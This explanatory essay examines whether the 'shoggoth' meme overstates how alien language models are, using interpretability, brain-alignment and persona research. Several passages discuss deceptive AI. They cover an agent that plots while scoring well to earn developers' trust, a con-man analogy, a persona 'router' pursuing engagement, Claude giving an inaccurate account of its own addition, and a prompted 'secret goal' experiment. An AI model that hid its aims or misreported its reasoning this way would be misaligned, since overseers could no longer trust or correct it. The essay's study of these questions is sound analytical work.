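# The objection that the shoggoth meme overstates how alien language models are

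## What the shoggoth meme claims and who objects to it

The shoggoth meme is a drawing of a tentacled monster holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a large language model (a "model" for short), a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then generate text. The mask stands for the later training that gives a chatbot its friendly manner. The drawing appeared on Twitter in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the New York Times explained it the following May.

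Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who call themselves AI optimists, are among the researchers who think the picture is wrong. They argue that a model that learns from human writing learns human concepts, so an incomprehensible monster is a poor likeness of it. Whether they are right depends a lot on what "alien" means, and people on both sides use the word in at least three senses.

### From base model to assistant

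Most of a model's training happens in a first stage, called pretraining. The training program takes a passage of text, hides what comes next, and has the model assign a probability to every possible continuation. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the true continuation gets a slightly higher probability next time. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true continuation, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. Pretraining repeats this over a vast body of mostly human-written text.

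The penalty depends only on the prediction and doesn't directly constrain how the model arrives at it, which leads people to suspect that the model works in an alien way. The objection starts from the fact that the text comes from people.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering people. Given a list of exam questions, it may continue with another question. In *The Meaning of Shoggoth AI Memes*, a 2023 thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader passed on reports that base models are less human-like to talk to, with odd loops and some creepy exchanges, and guessed that these creepy exchanges inspired the meme.

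A base model can also write as many different characters, or personas. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus' Simulators*, took this idea from an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus and illustrated it with Darth Vader. If a user asks the model whether it likes them, it will write a threat to destroy them when it is writing as Vader and a yes when it is writing as a kindly assistant. According to Alexander, neither answer is a lie, because each is what the character would say and not a report of the model's feelings.

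Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of example answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kind they rate highly. This training makes one persona, the helpful assistant that users meet, the default.

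### The drawing and what its creator meant

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. They are huge, shapeless masses of black slime that sprout eyes and limbs as their tasks require. An ancient extraterrestrial race bred them as servants, and they later rebelled.

The meme began as a reply to a tweet of 30 December 2022, in which @lovetheusers wrote that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, answered with two crude black-and-white monsters side by side, the left labelled "GPT-3" and the right "GPT-3 + RLHF". The monsters are identical except that the right one has a smiley-face mask on a tentacle. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* reproduces the exchange.

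In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), a study of the meme's history, Goujon and Ricci point out that the model behind ChatGPT was actually GPT-3.5 and that the monsters' outline comes from the world of the webcomic *Homestuck*. They also connect the drawing with the claim in the original exchange that "GPT-3 is a mirror." On that reading, what people could not face was a reflection of humanity, assembled from human writing. This is an odd origin for a picture that now stands for the inhuman, and it is close to what the optimists say.

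The most widely seen version, posted on 5 February 2023 by a user called @anthrupad, turned the joke into a diagram of training. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* explains that the creature's body stands for unsupervised learning (here another name for pretraining), a small human face growing out of it for supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley on a stick, with the words "cherry on top", for RLHF. The cherry alludes to a 2016 comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who likened the information that a system gets from unsupervised learning to the bulk of a cake, from supervised learning to the icing, and from reinforcement learning to the cherry. In this version at least, then, the mask is small because RLHF supplies little information compared with the other stages of training. Its size doesn't show how far RLHF changes the model's workings, since a little training might in principle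 reorganise a great deal.

The meme spread quickly from there. Elon Musk posted a shoggoth on 22 February, which drew 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme. In March Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used the labelled drawing in a thread explaining the stages of training. Goujon and Ricci report that the thread had nearly 700,000 views. Kevin Roose's New York Times article followed on 30 May.

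The meme has also lasted. Lambert shows shoggoth stickers from a December 2025 party and thinks the joke is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models. In the comments on *The LLM Shoggoth Meme Is Weirder Than You Think* (2026), a member of the team at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, reports that colleagues say "shoggoth" instead of "LLM". The commenter explains that this reminds them they are working with something alien that they do not fundamentally understand or trust.

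Roose had asked the creator what the image meant, and O'Toole (2024) quotes the passage in *Meme in AI*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The creator said the shoggoth represents something that thinks in a way humans do not understand and that is "totally different from the way that humans think". The comparison did not necessarily imply that the model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable. This leaves both possibilities open but makes no claim about what a model wants. Lovecraft's story can be read the same way. *The LLM Shoggoth Meme Is Weirder Than You Think* observes that Lovecraft gives the shoggoths no motive for their revolt, and compares the revolt to the malfunction of a badly calibrated machine.

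Readers often see more in the picture than its creator explained to Roose. O'Toole's interpretation adds a claim about aims, that AI systems are creatures "indifferent to the desires and needs of humanity" and that the mask lets them pretend to care.

Tetraspace, the meme's creator, may have meant something stronger by the mask than the interview shows. When the 2026 essay described the drawing as a satire on the view that RLHF merely masks an alien thing, a commenter replied that Tetraspace agreed with that view. This is second-hand, but it fits the drawing, which shows the same body on both sides. On this reading, the meme claims that a model thinks in a way unlike ours and that RLHF leaves that thinking unchanged behind a pleasant front.

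### The optimists and their argument

Belrose headed interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, at the nonprofit EleutherAI. In September 2023, Pope, from Oregon State University, won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the university's *The conscience of AI*. His essay disputed the premises of the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new domains and its behaviour no longer matches human values.

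Late that year the two launched the AI Optimists website with an essay called "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), a safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, replied on 1 December in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, which quotes the essay at length. One of the essay's arguments compares models with children. Parents cannot read or edit a child's brain and must rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well. Developers can inspect and adjust every parameter of a model, so they should be better at instilling values than parents are.

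Belrose has also written about the meme directly, in a post quoted in *AI #46*, a January 2024 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. She compares the odds of "alien shoggoths" arising in a neural network with the odds of a Boltzmann brain, a working brain formed by the chance motion of particles. The molecules of air in a closed room can be arranged in a vast number of ways, nearly all of which amount to the same still air. A network's parameters also have countless possible settings, and she holds that virtually all of these correspond to some simple behaviour. If so, we can't infer much about the chance of getting a strange mechanism from the number that a network could contain. She adds that larger networks can represent more mechanisms, so on the pessimists' view they should be less likely to generalise as intended, but she says scaling up never makes generalisation worse.

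The same issue includes the opposite view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists. He argues that a mind that learns to predict the next word of a hundred customers getting drunk in a bar does not get drunk, and that a mind that learns to predict nice people need not become nice. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that a bigger network gets better at the exact task its developers set, which may differ from the one they intended.

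A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the newsletter, which appeared there as *AI #47*, thought Belrose and Yudkowsky were both far too confident. The reader argued that Belrose had no grounds for giving odds as low as those of a Boltzmann brain, and that Yudkowsky did not know how training generalises, yet treated every mechanism he could name as about equally likely. Humans usually learn to predict niceness by learning to be nice, so the reader thought that outcome should be considered more likely than a random draw would make it, even if nobody can say how much. The reader's position seems the strongest of the three.

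The objection from human text is separate from Belrose's counting argument, which doesn't depend on people having written the training text. The objection responds more directly to the meme creator's explanation because it is about how a model thinks. The four steps below reconstruct it from the optimists' essays and comments, in wording that is neither Belrose's nor Pope's.

1. Human text shapes the model. People wrote most of what a model learns to predict, so the patterns it picks up are patterns in what people notice, say and do.
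2. Predicting that text well requires human concepts. To continue a story in which one character hides a betrayal from another, a model has to keep track of who believes what, and of what betrayal is.
3. Later training builds on those concepts, and so does more than add a mask. When raters reward honest answers, the easiest change is to put a concept of honesty that the model already has in charge of more of its behaviour.
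4. Therefore the monster misleads. Human concepts run through the base model as well as the assistant, and there is no incomprehensible creature for the smiley face to cover.

The first step is hard to dispute for pretraining as developers have practised it, but its scope is limited. Byrnes complained that the whole case for easy control assumes future AI will learn much as the models of 2023 did, from human data with RLHF or something like it at the end. He expects the most powerful systems to learn in other ways, and he asked Belrose and Pope to say plainly that their essay would not apply to those systems. The concern also applies to language models, because the more of a model's behaviour comes from trial and error on tasks, the less it matters that the pretraining text was human.

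The argument depends mostly on its second step, and "requires" is a strong word, because a model might predict human sentences using regularities that no human uses. In the 2023 thread on the meme, one reader argued that a shoggoth would be less efficient than a simpler structure that predicted the text equally well. The obvious reply, also made in the thread, is that people who believe in the shoggoth think the inhuman reasoner *is* the simplest structure. Arguments about simplicity can't get past this disagreement without experiments on what models represent.

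The third step depends on what RLHF strengthens. "Mask" is the wrong word if RLHF ties the model's conduct to its concept of honesty, but about right if RLHF teaches the model when to produce honest-sounding text, whether or not anything like a separate mind is behind the mask.

### Three senses of "alien"

The conclusion in step 4 also needs a sense of "alien" to deny, and there are three that matter.

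A model is alien in mechanism if it reaches its answers by computations unlike those people use. *AI #47* describes a chess model with only 50 million parameters that plays at a rating of about 1500. It draws a substantial number of games against Stockfish 9, an engine rated around 2700, which a human rated 1800 would almost never do. It also blunders rather badly. No human of that strength plays like this, which suggests that the model chooses its moves in an unhuman way.

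A model is alien in its concepts if it sorts the world into categories that people do not have or cannot grasp. An example would be a model that grouped sentences by a property that predicted the next word very well but that no reader could name or recognise, even after studying a thousand examples.

A model is alien in its motives if its aims are unlike human aims, whatever its outputs suggest. An example would be an assistant that wrote warmly about wanting to help, while the system producing the words aimed only at a high score from its raters.

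A model can be alien in one of these ways without being alien in the others. The chess model also keeps track of the position on the board in a form that researchers can recognise, so it seems to be alien in mechanism while sharing at least one concept with every human player. A medical model might pick out drugs by molecular categories that no chemist could follow and still aim only to cure the patient. And a model could have thoroughly human concepts but non-human aims, just as a confidence trickster can understand what people mean by honesty without being honest.

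The trickster also shows that a model can be humanlike without being safe. A reader in *The Meaning of Shoggoth AI Memes* pointed out that the training text includes writing by people without empathy, who can often communicate much as others do. A model that resembled them would be humanlike, but that would not make it more trustworthy.

Tetraspace's comment to Roose was about how the model thinks, which is primarily a claim about mechanism, while steps 1 and 2 of the objection are about concepts. Both claims could easily be true of the same model, since it could work in ways that no person does and still use concepts that every person has. Tetraspace and the optimists therefore have no disagreement up to this point. They disagree about motives, which enter only at step 3. If RLHF builds on the model's concept of kindness, it can change what the model aims at, but if it only adds a mask,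 the aims stay as pretraining left them.

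## Whether training on human text gives a model human concepts

The first two steps of the objection are that human text shapes a model, and that predicting this text well requires human concepts. To see why the second step is plausible, suppose that in a story Anna puts her key in a box, and Ben moves it to a drawer while she is out. The model must then predict the next word after "Anna came home, wanted her key, and looked in the". If it relied only on which words tend to occur near "key", it would split its probability between "box" and "drawer". A model that kept track of what Anna believes would put most of its probability on "box" and get a smaller penalty in training. Human writing is full of such passages about other people and objects, and keeping track of beliefs helps with all of them, so training should favour it over a separate rule for each case.

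Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, suggest that abstractions based on meaning emerge because they are useful compressions for prediction. They tested models on instructions for fictional languages whose rules go against the patterns of ordinary text. The prompts contained no example outputs, so a model that could only reuse familiar word sequences should have failed. They ran five models, including one base model, 50 times on each rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, although performance varied a lot and familiar phrasing still strongly influenced the outputs. These results count against the idea that models only recombine surface patterns, but they don't show whether the abstractions are the ones people use. Zimmerman and colleagues say they are not claiming human-equivalent understanding.

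### Pope on the range of possible minds

Pope gave a further reason to expect some likeness in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, his March 2023 reply to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky had pictured the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope called this "extremely misleading" because the size of a space is a poor guide to how similar two things from it will be. Real-world data with many dimensions usually occupy a minute part of the space available. For example, almost every possible arrangement of a million coloured pixels is noise, and only a tiny fraction are images a camera might produce.

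Pope thinks the minds we could build soon are a small fraction of possible minds. Few learning processes work well, and the best ones resemble the brain in learning mostly by prediction, with relatively little reinforcement, although their designers mostly weren't trying to copy it. Once developers choose a learning process and the data, not much else can vary. As evidence, he cites one experiment that stitched together networks from separate training runs, and another that trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. The data come mostly from human text, and he expects this to make the resulting minds more like ours than the learning process alone would.

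Both experiments compare networks with other networks, so they are evidence that similar training produces similar models. Those models could still all be very different from people. The comparison with the brain has some support. *Brain-AI convergence*, a review, describes recent work suggesting that people can learn from experience language functions that earlier theorists took to be innate. But a child learns from sights, hunger and other people as well as from words, and similar learning processes can produce different results from different input. On Pope's argument, the text is the main thing that would make a model similar to us, and whether it does is a question for experiments.

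### What brain recordings show

One kind of experiment compares a model's internal activity with that of a brain taking in the same text. Volunteers lie in a scanner and listen to a story. Researchers run the story through a model as well and record the numbers it computes at each word. They then look for a formula that turns those numbers into the brain activity. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, the formula has the form

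predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the model's internal numbers and the w's are weights. The researchers choose the weights using one part of the recording, predict the activity in the rest, and score the model by how closely the prediction and the recording agree. A good score means that some of the information in that bit of brain is also in the model, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

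In 2023, people on LessWrong who doubted that models are very alien were citing such studies, including Caucheteux and King's *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022). Caucheteux and King measured blood flow and magnetic fields in the brains of 102 people, recording each person for two hours, to study their responses to 400 separate sentences. Across a variety of language models, similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well the model could predict words from their context, as one would expect from the optimists' second step. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), Goldstein, Ham and colleagues found that the sequence of a model's layers corresponds to the timing of language processing in the brain.

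Some of the published evidence is weaker than it looks. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* re-examined three widely used sets of brain recordings and found that some influential results came from shuffling the data before splitting it into parts for choosing weights and for testing. Brain signals change slowly, so shuffling puts near-duplicates of many test moments among those used to choose the weights. A word's position and the rate at which words arrived also predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did, and they fully explained the success of untrained models. Many studies avoid these mistakes, so the match between models and brains is probably real, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact scores.

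Even a well-supported match between a model and the brain may cover only part of the mind. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes research on the brain's language network, which responds to sentences but not to nonverbal tasks involving numbers, actions or other people's thoughts. A model could match this network closely and have little in common with the rest of the brain. Newer results weaken this reply. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* found that a model given only captions of natural scenes formed representations that predicted activity across the higher visual areas of people looking at photographs of those scenes. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) ranked six specialised models by how well each predicted activity inside a given brain system compared with outside it, and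 found that the models better fit the systems for their own domains.

Why models match brain data is also disputed. The brain, like a model, might work by predicting the next word. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests instead that models fit brain data because they have discovered a rich set of language features, which would be useful to a brain whether or not it works by prediction. This explanation undercuts the claim that models and brains share a mechanism, but it lends some support to the view that models learn human concepts, because it implies that both pick up the same features. Models and brains could still use those features for different purposes.

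A more basic limit is that a high score can't show that the model contains only what the brain contains, because the formula can give a weight of zero to any of the model's numbers it doesn't need. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives a mundane example of something extra. Models learn to predict the characters that start a new line, which isn't part of ordinary human competence in language. Models can also lack something the brain contains. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* reports a poor fit to the brain on word order, which is the only difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

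### Superhuman prediction and Kokotajlo's clusters

Models are also far better than people at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word), which is the task they are pretrained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess passages from the web one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

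Part of the gap comes from the odd way models divide text into tokens, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second game, 54 people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another. They did worse than a small version of GPT-2 there too, though some found the scoring hard to follow.

This result is surprising because people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A model therefore has to use some of its capacity for features that improve its predictions but don't affect whether a reader finds the text coherent. If models have alien concepts, they seem likely to be among these features, but the features could also be mundane, such as the frequencies of rare surnames. One reader in the LessWrong thread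 *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* said it was unclear whether superhuman prediction reflects a fundamental difference or only a different specialisation, and it still seems unclear.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, made a broader case in the same thread. He imagined having full access to the cognition of every living person and every language model, and using cluster analysis to group them by similarity. He expected two clusters, one of all the humans and one of all the models. He argued that models have no bodily senses, read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, have far fewer parameters than the brain, and learn by a different rule. He thought each of these was likely to affect cognition more than typical differences between people, such as childhood culture or first language. Even if he was wrong about several of the differences,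 he thought the rest should keep the clusters apart.

Kokotajlo is probably right about the two clusters, but the result depends on what the analysis measures. A hundred French novels and their English translations would form two clusters if grouped by vocabulary, but a hundred pairs if grouped by plot. Most of the differences on his list concern how a model is built and trained, so they mainly bear on whether its mechanism is alien. He partly concedes this. The likeliest alternative he could think of was a division by language, which would group English-speaking people with mostly-English models, and he said that such a result would be about which concepts a system uses and not about its goals, values or architecture.

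### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Another reader in the thread suspected that models add numbers in a very inhuman way, despite getting common sums right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) later examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. The researchers approximated part of the model with a more readable substitute made of "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influence which others, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

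Given 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once. One path estimates the sum's rough size, with features for adding something near 57 feeding into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature responds to a 6 and a 9, as if looking them up in a memorised table, and gives a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

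When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no such procedure in the features they traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, by being trained directly to predict the next token correctly.

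So the model's mechanism is somewhat alien here, although a person might also combine an estimate with a memorised table. The concepts are familiar, since anyone who can add understands "near 92" and "ends in 5". The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995 by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. No reader would work out a date this way, but the arithmetic is easy to follow once someone points it out.

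Other tasks gave more humanlike results. When the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before starting the second line, then wrote the line to lead up to that word. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a different final word at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A human poet could well choose the rhyme first too, so the mechanism isn't entirely alien.

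The same study has some of the best evidence on concepts. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much the same features for smallness and for opposites each time, and other features put the answer into the right language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with ones for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. English remained the default in some respects, but features that work across three languages clearly represent more than which words occur together.

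These examples were all selected from cases where the method worked. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Comparing human and model concepts

A model could share the human concept of smallness but have a rather different concept of justice or grief. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models produce for abstract concepts. It sorted these properties into categories, such as sensorimotor (to do with perceiving and moving) and social, and checked whether people and models used the same categories for the same concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models sometimes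 used a category about as often overall as people did, but for different words.

Larger models did not reliably do better in the property-listing task, which counts against the idea that better prediction keeps making a model more like us. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that larger models did match brain data better. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. A list of properties shows what a model associates with a concept when asked. A model could list unusual properties of grief and still correctly track who is grieving in a story.

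*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between people and models depended on how it was measured. People's ratings of sentences correlated with the GPT model's at roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The paper also tested whether the model treated two sentences as alike when people did. Agreement on this test was substantially lower, and consistently lower than agreement among people, though for sarcasm and Gen Z slang it was still between 0.55 and 0.75 in the second of two studies. These results suggest that the model organises figurative language somewhat differently from people, but in categories people can still recognise.

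### Concepts with no human counterpart

The strongest challenge to the second step is that experiments may find human concepts because researchers look for them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that many methods start from human labels. For example, to test whether a model represents truth, researchers label statements true or false and look for an internal pattern that separates the two groups. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge it by whether they can name what it finds. Both kinds of method could miss any number of alien concepts.

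Pierucci and colleagues call the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses M, and the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts H. Anything in M but not in H is a "xeno-representation". To show that there is room for xeno-representations, they point out that if a model's internal state can take N values, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide those states into two groups. With N at only 300, this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so human descriptions of manageable length could not cover them all.

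The count is very weak evidence about actual models. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions are arbitrary and that only experiments can establish which ones a trained model uses. Belrose's point about the air in a room also applies here, since the number of possible arrangements doesn't determine how likely the strange ones are.

They therefore propose testing whether a candidate xeno-representation recurs across contexts, whether changing it has consistent effects on what the model does, and whether attempts to describe its meaning stay weak or unstable. One of their hypothetical examples, a "syntactic braid", would track a joint relation between clause depth, punctuation, sentence length and position in the text that matches no category in grammar. Even a real discovery would be hard to interpret, because someone may later find a good description for a pattern that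 nobody can describe today. Xeno-representations are a serious possibility, but nobody has confirmed a case.

Pierucci and colleagues also separate this possibility from other things people mean by "alien", such as having abilities that exceed ours, having motives unlike ours, or producing ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. Only a distinction that people cannot grasp at all is alien in the strong conceptual sense. Superior ability doesn't make a system alien in this sense, since it could outperform people at everything while thinking much as they do.

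Pierucci and colleagues' example of alien ability is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describing advanced AI as an "alien mind". The phrase comes from the title of his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which he writes of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He says that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, but he also argues that because it comes from a fundamentally different process, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". That is a warning about motives, so the essay is about more than alien ability. His argument also conflicts with Pope's view that brains and AI systems learn on similar principles. On concepts, Pachocki is closer to the optimists, since he describes systems that work through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour.

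His essay also bears on Byrnes's worry that future AI will learn less from human text. It describes the growth of reasoning models, which developers train further to form their own chains of thought. Pierucci and colleagues cite an early study by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which AI agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a task that rewarded only success. The agents' messages remained useful to each other but drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent this.

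## Whether a separate mind with its own aims lies behind the assistant

A model could represent kindness much as people do and still not be kind. The third step of the objection, that later training does more than add a mask, is meant to address this possibility. On the opposing view, the model's human concepts belong to a single hidden mind that plays the assistant for its own purposes, and training only makes it better at playing the part.

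### The actress and the masks

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the opposing view, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), compares the model to an actress. He imagines an outside mind that knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. If this mind became an actress and played you, she would make your mistakes on stage but wouldn't be as error-prone as you are.

He adds that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model is given each product first and has to factorise it to predict what follows. Because predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human, he thinks it would be surprising if models did it by thinking as humans do.

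This argument is about ability and ways of thinking, and it bears on motives only if we add Eliezer Yudkowsky's other claim, that a mind can predict nice people without becoming nice. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, describes modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, so on this view nobody chooses the AIs' preferences.

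Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that a model is a predictor and probably thinks in very unhuman ways. But he pointed out that the training penalty doesn't settle whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. If a user asks for a plan to cut a firm's costs, the model in the first case plans in some way of its own and uses the result to predict the human's answer. The comparison to an actress fits this case much better than the second, in which the model gets the plan by working out how a human planner would reason and may also take on the planner's habits and scruples.

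In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, two characters argue over the comparison. Simplicia, the optimist, says that we only need the AI to behave nicely, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character. Doomimir, the pessimist, replies that a con man may repay a $5 loan only because he hopes for a larger one.

Doomimir's better argument is that a model of a nice person is useful for predicting what raters will approve of, but he sees no reason for it to take over the whole system, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't take over your brain. Simplicia answers that this assumes an agent who was there from the start and consults a model of nice people, and that a language model contains no such agent. Doomimir replies "For now", because he expects more powerful systems to search for ways to reach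 goals. At this point the actress comparison is a forecast about future AI rather than a description of the chatbots people were using.

In March 2023 the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI published *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* The post compares people who believe in a hidden agent to the victims of a shell game, who bet on which shell covers the ball after the scammer has removed it. The post suggests that a model might be a pile of masks with no true self among them. Superhuman ability wouldn't prove otherwise, since a model could outdo any one person by using a doctor's mask for medicine and a poet's for verse.

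Ronny Fernandez answered that the shoggoth was meant to be whatever process gets a low penalty on predicting tokens, not another character, and that the place to look for it is in the probabilities the model assigns rather than the text. He imagined an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Someone could arrange the balls to simulate a creature bent on conquering the ball world, or one that wants only a pint of chocolate ice cream. The agent has the same goal in both cases, and it has nothing to do with conquest or ice cream. Fernandez didn't think current models were mind-like enough to have goals, but he expected that a good enough predictor would be, and that its goal could be pretty much anything.

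If the shoggoth is just the process that predicts tokens, it exists, but its existence doesn't show that it has aims. As Robert_AIZI replied, physics can produce human beings without wanting anything. Another commenter separated two meanings of "goal". In the behavioural sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about a certain result, so any well-trained model has the goal of predicting text. In the mechanistic sense, a system has a goal if it represents the result and chooses actions by comparing that representation with what it perceives. A hidden agent needs a mechanistic goal. When Robert_AIZI asked for evidence, a commenter who thought the shoggoth was a sophisticated reasoner offered nothing decisive.

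### Whether developers can shape aims directly

Pope and Belrose think training changes a model's aims as well as its outward behavior. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they consider an AI that is secretly planning to kill you. They argue that gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter in whatever direction lowers the penalty, would act on the circuitry behind the plot, because that circuitry could be taken apart and reused to improve performance.

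Soares had said that an AI would easily learn what humans want but wouldn't care. Pope also argued against this, saying that human values are easy for a model to absorb and to connect to its decisions, so a model that is getting steadily more capable should be aligned before it can destroy civilisation by itself.

The argument that training would remove a hidden plot is convincing if the plot sits idle, since parameters that never help with the training tasks are wasted. It is less convincing for an agent that gets good scores *because* it is plotting, and behaves well so that its developers will trust it later. Such an agent could score as well as an honest one, which would leave gradient descent no difference in penalty to act on.

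Byrnes objected that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He expects the most powerful AI to be more like a brain, learning from reward and continually changing its own parameters as it works. He guesses that such systems update their desires by a much cruder process than gradient descent. They would also be harder to test, because even reading a newspaper would slightly change an AI after developers had tested it. He objected less to the optimists' case for language models. He thought that if future AI is trained as current models are, many of the essay's claims are plausible, but so are more pessimistic accounts.

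Belrose, speaking only for herself, denied that the arguments depend on AI being anything like a language model. She thinks they hold as long as developers adjust a system's circuitry directly rather than relying on external rewards and punishments. If the system keeps learning, developers can let it learn in various test environments and see what happens.

Belrose's reply may be enough to defend the claim that AI is easy to control, but it does not rely on human text. Her argument applies to any network that developers can adjust directly, so it gives no reason to expect the network to be humanlike. Even if she is right that developers will be able to give a very strange system good aims, the shoggoth would still be a fair picture of that system.

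### The persona selection model

Anthropic researchers have since worked out a detailed version of the view that the assistant is a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, credit the idea to earlier writers, including Janus. It has four steps:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate the people and characters who appear in its text, including real and fictional AIs.
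2. Developers give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's lines. Even a base model can do this in a rudimentary way.
3. Post-training, their term for everything after pretraining, refines the model's idea of who the Assistant is. When it rewards an answer, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would give that answer.
4. Users then deal mainly with this character, and its traits explain most of what the system does.

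Some of the evidence comes from inside models. When researchers strengthen features that respond to sycophantic or secretive people in ordinary text, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive. Marks and colleagues also describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity with the Assistant at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing a model the other way seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. The same direction exists in base models, so post-training didn't create it.

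An experiment on Claude Opus 4 also suggests that the model was playing a character drawn from text. Researchers wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The model was probably filling in what a fictional AI would be hiding, though a reader who saw only the output might think it had revealed a goal of its own.

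It is uncertain whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the model is a masked shoggoth with alien goals of its own, and it could drop the character to pursue them. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, the router might learn to switch persona whenever a user seemed to be losing interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas wanted it. The Assistant might also be a role played by another humanlike persona.

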